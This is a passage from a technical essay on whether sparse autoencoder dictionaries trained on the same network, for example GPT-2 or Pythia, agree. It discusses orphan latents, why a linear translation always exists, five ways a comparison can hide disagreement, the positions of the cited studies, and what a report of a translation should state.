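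How exact a reduction needs to be may depend on what it is for. Franklin (2026), in *Against Rigour*, argues that the pursuit of rigour has distracted philosophers of physics from the questions that led them to study reduction, and that informal standards would often answer those questions better. A researcher with two dictionaries often wants to know whether a finding about a latent in one still holds in the other. Li's limit of 0.25 on the difference between two effects is an informal standard that would be too loose for listing all of a model's features, but could be good enough for choosing which latent to remove.

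## Can a successful translation hide disagreement that remains?

A translation can score well on its own test while the two dictionaries still support different claims about the network. How much this matters depends on whether the remaining differences are only in notation or one dictionary contains something that the other misses.

### The case that nothing is left to disagree about

Two surveyors who map the same field with differently rotated axes record different coordinates for the same trees, but they agree about the field because a fixed rule converts one set of coordinates into the other. Two dictionaries can be related in the same way. In the earlier example of a circle covered by three latents, every latent was an orphan at the usual threshold, yet each was the exact sum of two latents in the other dictionary.

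Gerasimov and colleagues provide the best evidence that real dictionaries behave like this. Unstable latents from different runs lie in similar parts of activation space, and removing them hardly affects reconstruction or prediction. They are also less likely than stable latents to fire very strongly. The GPT-2 latents that had a match in the next layer's dictionary were mostly stable, so latents that fail to translate between seeds also tend not to persist through the network. Translating the stable latents one by one and the unstable ones as a group might cover nearly everything the network relies on.

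The shared region fills more than half of the 768 dimensions, which weakens this argument. On average, a subspace of its effective rank contains 59% to 65% of a random direction's squared length, so overlap between runs is evidence of shared structure only to the extent that it exceeds this level.

The synthetic test that supports the argument also counts against calling the choice of directions harmless. Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 definite features in the plane used in that test. Two SAEs with different directions in the plane can both misrepresent those features, and translating one into the other wouldn't correct either. The researchers also name recovering the individual features of such regions as a goal for future work, which makes sense only if those features exist.

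### The case that something is

Some of the latents that fail to translate have clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose scored descriptions of the latents in two Pythia dictionaries, and the average detection score was 0.72, with a quarter of latents above 0.8. One orphan (score 0.91) fires on "the" and other common words in formal legal language, such as licences and court documents. Its partner in the other run (cosine 0.27) fires on punctuation and short words that join clauses. Another orphan (score 0.85) fires on abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations, and its partner fires on punctuation. Paulo and Belrose chose examples with a good description in one run and a poor one in the other, so these pairs are evidence that such cases exist but not of how common they are.

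Orphans like these matter most for claims that something is absent. If one dictionary has a latent for legal phrasing and the other doesn't, the first researcher can still claim to have found such a latent, but the second is wrong to claim that the network has none. Guaranteeing a model's safety by listing all its features would depend on claims of absence. A translation that covers only the shared latents can't reveal this kind of conflict, because it leaves out the latent in question.

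Disagreement about latents may also matter even when they contribute little on average. Suvorikova and colleagues found substantial disagreement among low-energy latents (those with a low average squared strength) in larger dictionaries, although their method gives such latents little weight.

Both cases can be right because they concern different uses. The evidence favours the view that little is lost when the goal is to predict the network's average behaviour, but it doesn't support that view when the goal is to find everything the network represents about a rare topic.

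### Why some translation always exists

A linear translation between two dictionaries exists almost regardless of what they contain. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, and any 768 linearly independent directions form a basis for that space. If dictionary B contains 768 such directions, every direction in dictionary A is an exact weighted sum of at most 768 of B's. In matrix form, with one decoder direction per column, there are weights $W$ such that

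$$D_A = D_B W.$$

For any code $z_A$ it follows that

$$D_B\,(W z_A) = D_A z_A,$$

so the translated code $W z_A$ gives exactly the same reconstruction as the original on every activation. The only requirement is that B's directions span the space. A dictionary of random directions would do as well as a trained one.

The translated code may contain negative strengths, which an SAE can't produce. If B's directions surround the origin, non-negative weights on at most 768 of them are still enough to write each direction in A, which avoids the negative strengths. A set of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions almost certainly surrounds the origin.

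Translating codes from one dictionary to another and back can return every code unchanged even if the two dictionaries have nothing in common. If both dictionaries span the space and have the same width, and negative strengths are allowed, there are weights $W$ with an exact inverse, which undoes the translation.

Such a translation differs from a meaningful one in how many latents it uses. It may replace a single latent with 768, as many as the activation has dimensions. A translation that uses only a few latents is much harder to achieve by chance. The table gives rough estimates of how much of a direction's squared length the best choice from 16,384 random latents would capture in 768 dimensions.

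| Latents allowed | Share captured by random latents |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 2.5% |
| 4 | about 10% |
| 8 | about 20% |
| 768 | 100% |

A claim that some latents capture 90% of another latent's direction can't be interpreted without the number of latents used and a random control. Four latents capturing that much would be strong evidence of a connection, but several hundred might do so by chance.

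If the weights come from fitting data, the translation also has to work on new data. Suppose a researcher uses 10,000 tokens to fit weights that predict the strength of one latent in B from the strengths of all 16,384 latents in A. There are more weights than tokens, so if the tokens' codes in A are linearly independent, the fit will be perfect even if random numbers replace the strengths in B. The researcher would need new tokens to detect this.

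Li's ridge regression meets these requirements better than most tests, because Li fitted the weights on 500 images and tested them on 500 others. But it turned almost none of the weak matches into good ones. With thousands of directions available, it could almost certainly have reproduced each latent's direction. However, the weighted sum also had to be close to zero wherever the original latent was inactive, and translating directions alone does not help with that.

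### Five ways to miss a disagreement

#### Averaging over matched latents

A mean over matched pairs ignores every latent without a partner. Song and colleagues give a general version of their matching score for dictionaries of different widths, which averages over as many pairs as the narrower dictionary has latents. Suppose the wider dictionary contains exact copies of all 768 latents in the narrower one, plus 768 others. The score is 1, although half of the wider dictionary has no counterpart. Counting the unmatched latents as zero would give 0.5. (Their PW-MCC avoids the problem because it compares dictionaries of equal width.)

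A fair comparison would count every latent except dead ones, meaning those that never fire on a stated sample of text, and would report how many were excluded. Dead latents may already have distorted the comparisons of ReLU and TopK dictionaries.

Even an average over every latent can't show where the disagreement is. Suvorikova and colleagues' total cost for two dictionaries is

$$D = \sum_j a_j\, d_j,$$

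where $a_j$ is latent $j$'s share of the first dictionary's energy and $d_j$ is the average cost of moving that energy to its counterparts in the second. Like PW-MCC, the total can be the same for many small differences as for a few large ones, but the separate terms $a_j d_j$ distinguish the two cases. The same applies to different kinds of text. Two dictionaries might agree better on news than on program code for some latents and worse for others, and these changes can partly cancel in the total.

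#### Choosing the threshold afterwards

A researcher can make a translation look better or worse by choosing the threshold after seeing the results. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter cosine threshold lowered the share of stable latents for every type of SAE but left the ranking of the types unchanged. Their comparison of types is therefore more robust than any single figure, such as "52% stable".

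Fixing the threshold in advance, on dictionaries left out of the final comparison, prevents it from being chosen to suit the result. Li fixed the output test's bound of 0.25 and three comparisons before measuring the three main settings, and marked every later analysis as post hoc. In one comparison, the output test had to agree with itself across two halves of the images more than it agreed with the cosine rule, by a set margin. It did so in one setting, by a single pair out of 2,560, and in no setting on fresh images. A slightly different margin, chosen afterwards, could have turned this result into a finding or removed it.

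One reply is that researchers doing exploratory work have to choose some threshold, and that its exact value hardly matters when few cosines lie near it. In that case, a curve of the share of features matched against the threshold would be nearly flat around the chosen value. Researchers already have the cosines, so they can plot this curve with little extra work.

#### Checking one direction

Suppose dictionary A has one latent that fires on all birds and another for what is special about penguins. Dictionary B has a "bird" latent that doesn't fire on penguins and a merged latent that represents both the bird and penguin parts. The pattern in B is called feature absorption, and Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an idealised version of it.

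If penguins account for a third of the energy of A's "bird" latent, the method maps two thirds of that latent to B's "bird" and one third to the merged latent. In the opposite direction, all of B's "bird" maps to A's "bird". A researcher who translates only from B to A therefore sees a complete match and misses the third of A's latent that maps elsewhere.

Checking the translation in both directions reveals disagreement that a single direction can hide. One direction can still be enough for someone who only wants to reuse one dictionary's latent labels in another, as long as they don't conclude that the dictionaries agree.

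#### Scoring reconstruction but not edits

The dense translation $W$ reproduces every reconstruction exactly, so it passes any test that depends only on the reconstruction, including tests that feed the reconstruction back into the network and measure its predictions.

Prediction scores also depend on which baseline counts as 0%. Leask and colleagues' narrowest GPT-2 dictionary scores 91.5% if the baseline sets the activations to zero, but 87.6% if it replaces them with their average. Their widest dictionary scores 98.0% and 97.0% respectively, so the gap between the two dictionaries is 6.5 points with the first baseline and 9.4 with the second.

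Comparing the effects of removing matched latents is a more demanding test, but it is slower. Li suggests running it only on pairs where the cosine rule and the layer error disagree, and accepting the prediction where they agree. This would leave 37 to 68 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting to test, although 13 to 27 of the accepted predictions would still be wrong.

Someone who uses a dictionary only to describe activations may not need edits to agree. Agreement on removal also doesn't guarantee agreement on other edits. Li tested removal partly because it has no strength to tune, and cites a study that found that comparisons of edits across SAEs depend on how researchers set the edits' strength.

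#### Letting the translator do the work

A flexible enough translator can compute the second dictionary's code by itself. The same problem arises when researchers test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. They look for an abstraction map, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines as a translation of the network's states into the algorithm's states, and compare interventions on the two. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), every neural network implements every algorithm if the translation is unrestricted and some minimal conditions hold.

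For dictionaries, the simplest example is the rule from the previous section that decodes one SAE's code and encodes the result with the other SAE. If both SAEs reconstruct perfectly, this rule gives a perfect round trip even if their features differ. Round-trip error is therefore informative only if the translation doesn't use either SAE's encoder.

Restricting translators to simple rules partly fixes this, but the rules can be too simple. A researcher who allowed only weighted sums would miss the "and" rule for single coloured shapes and report a disagreement that doesn't exist. A better approach is to plot accuracy against translator size, both for the real dictionary and for a control with random directions. If a small translator works for the real dictionary but fails for the control, the accuracy reflects a relation between the dictionaries, whereas if both need a large translator,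 it mostly reflects the translator.

### Where the researchers disagree

Four of the main studies draw different conclusions from dictionaries that don't match. The table gives each study's recommendations and its interpretation of a latent without a counterpart.

| Study | A latent without a counterpart is | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | Information that a narrower dictionary lacks | Choose the width to suit the task, or look for other methods |
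| Paulo and Belrose | Often a meaningful feature that the other run missed | Treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations |
| Song and colleagues | Possibly an artefact of one run | Measure consistency and choose training methods that improve it |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Often one of several descriptions of a shared region | Look for structure across runs, and reuse the latents that reappear |

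Some of the differences are only in wording. Paulo and Belrose's title says that SAEs "learn different features", while Gerasimov and colleagues stress reproducible structure. Both can be true of the same dictionaries, because individual latents can differ while the groups they belong to span the same region. For example, Paulo and Belrose suggest that if some features are nonlinear, SAEs with different seeds might settle on different linear approximations of them.

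"Pragmatic" also has two meanings. Leask and colleagues use it to describe choosing a width by trying several on the task at hand. Paulo and Belrose call the decomposition itself "pragmatically useful", rather than a universal list of the features a model uses. One can accept the first claim without accepting the second. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

Song and colleagues' view is also closer to the others' than their title suggests. They don't expect perfect agreement on real data, and they list broader definitions of consistency, such as agreement between subspaces or functional effects, among the open problems. Under a subspace definition, Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents could count as partly consistent.

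Three disagreements remain after allowing for differences in wording. One is whether better training will make the differences between SAEs disappear. Song and colleagues argue that suitable SAEs already reach high consistency without any mechanism that forces them to agree. To Paulo and Belrose, SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% with longer training. This result lies between the two positions, but they measured it at only one width and layer of GPT-2.

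What a researcher should do with an unmatched latent depends on why it is unmatched. If it is probably an artefact, the researcher should set it aside until it reappears in another run. If it is a feature that the other run missed, training more dictionaries and collecting their unmatched latents would give a fuller picture. If it is one of many ways to describe a region, the researcher should analyse the whole group rather than that latent alone. Each explanation may be right for some latents, but the studies don't offer a reliable way to tell which one applies to a given latent.

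The third is whether a correct set of units exists. Song and colleagues validate their score against recovery of known true features, and their theorem specifies when two dictionaries must be the same. Paulo and Belrose instead describe finding features as dividing activation space into useful categories, which researchers can divide further. On their view, two good dictionaries could divide the space differently without either being wrong, whereas on Song and colleagues' view at least one of them has probably missed something.

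### What a report of a translation should state

Readers can judge a translation only if they can see what it left out and how much freedom it had. A report should therefore state:

- Coverage: the share of latents in each dictionary that have a counterpart in the other, measured in both directions. It should show how the share changes with the threshold, when the researchers chose the threshold, and how many dead latents they excluded.
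- Round-trip error: how much a code changes after translation into the other dictionary and back, without using either SAE's encoder.
- Agreement of edits: the share of matched pairs for which removing either latent has nearly the same effect on the network's output. Li recommends reporting this next to the share with a high decoder cosine.
- Sparsity cost: how many latents the translation uses for each original latent, and the L0 of the translated codes compared with the L0 of the second dictionary's own codes.
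- Controls: the results of the same procedure on random directions, on shuffled matches and on a network with random weights, along with results on data that played no part in the fitting. The report should also say what varied between the runs because, as Brzozowski and Chung point out, some studies vary the decoder's starting weights and others the order of the training data.
- Leftover latents: a list of the latents in each dictionary that the translation doesn't cover, with their firing rates, descriptions and detection scores, so that readers can check whether it includes the topics they care about.
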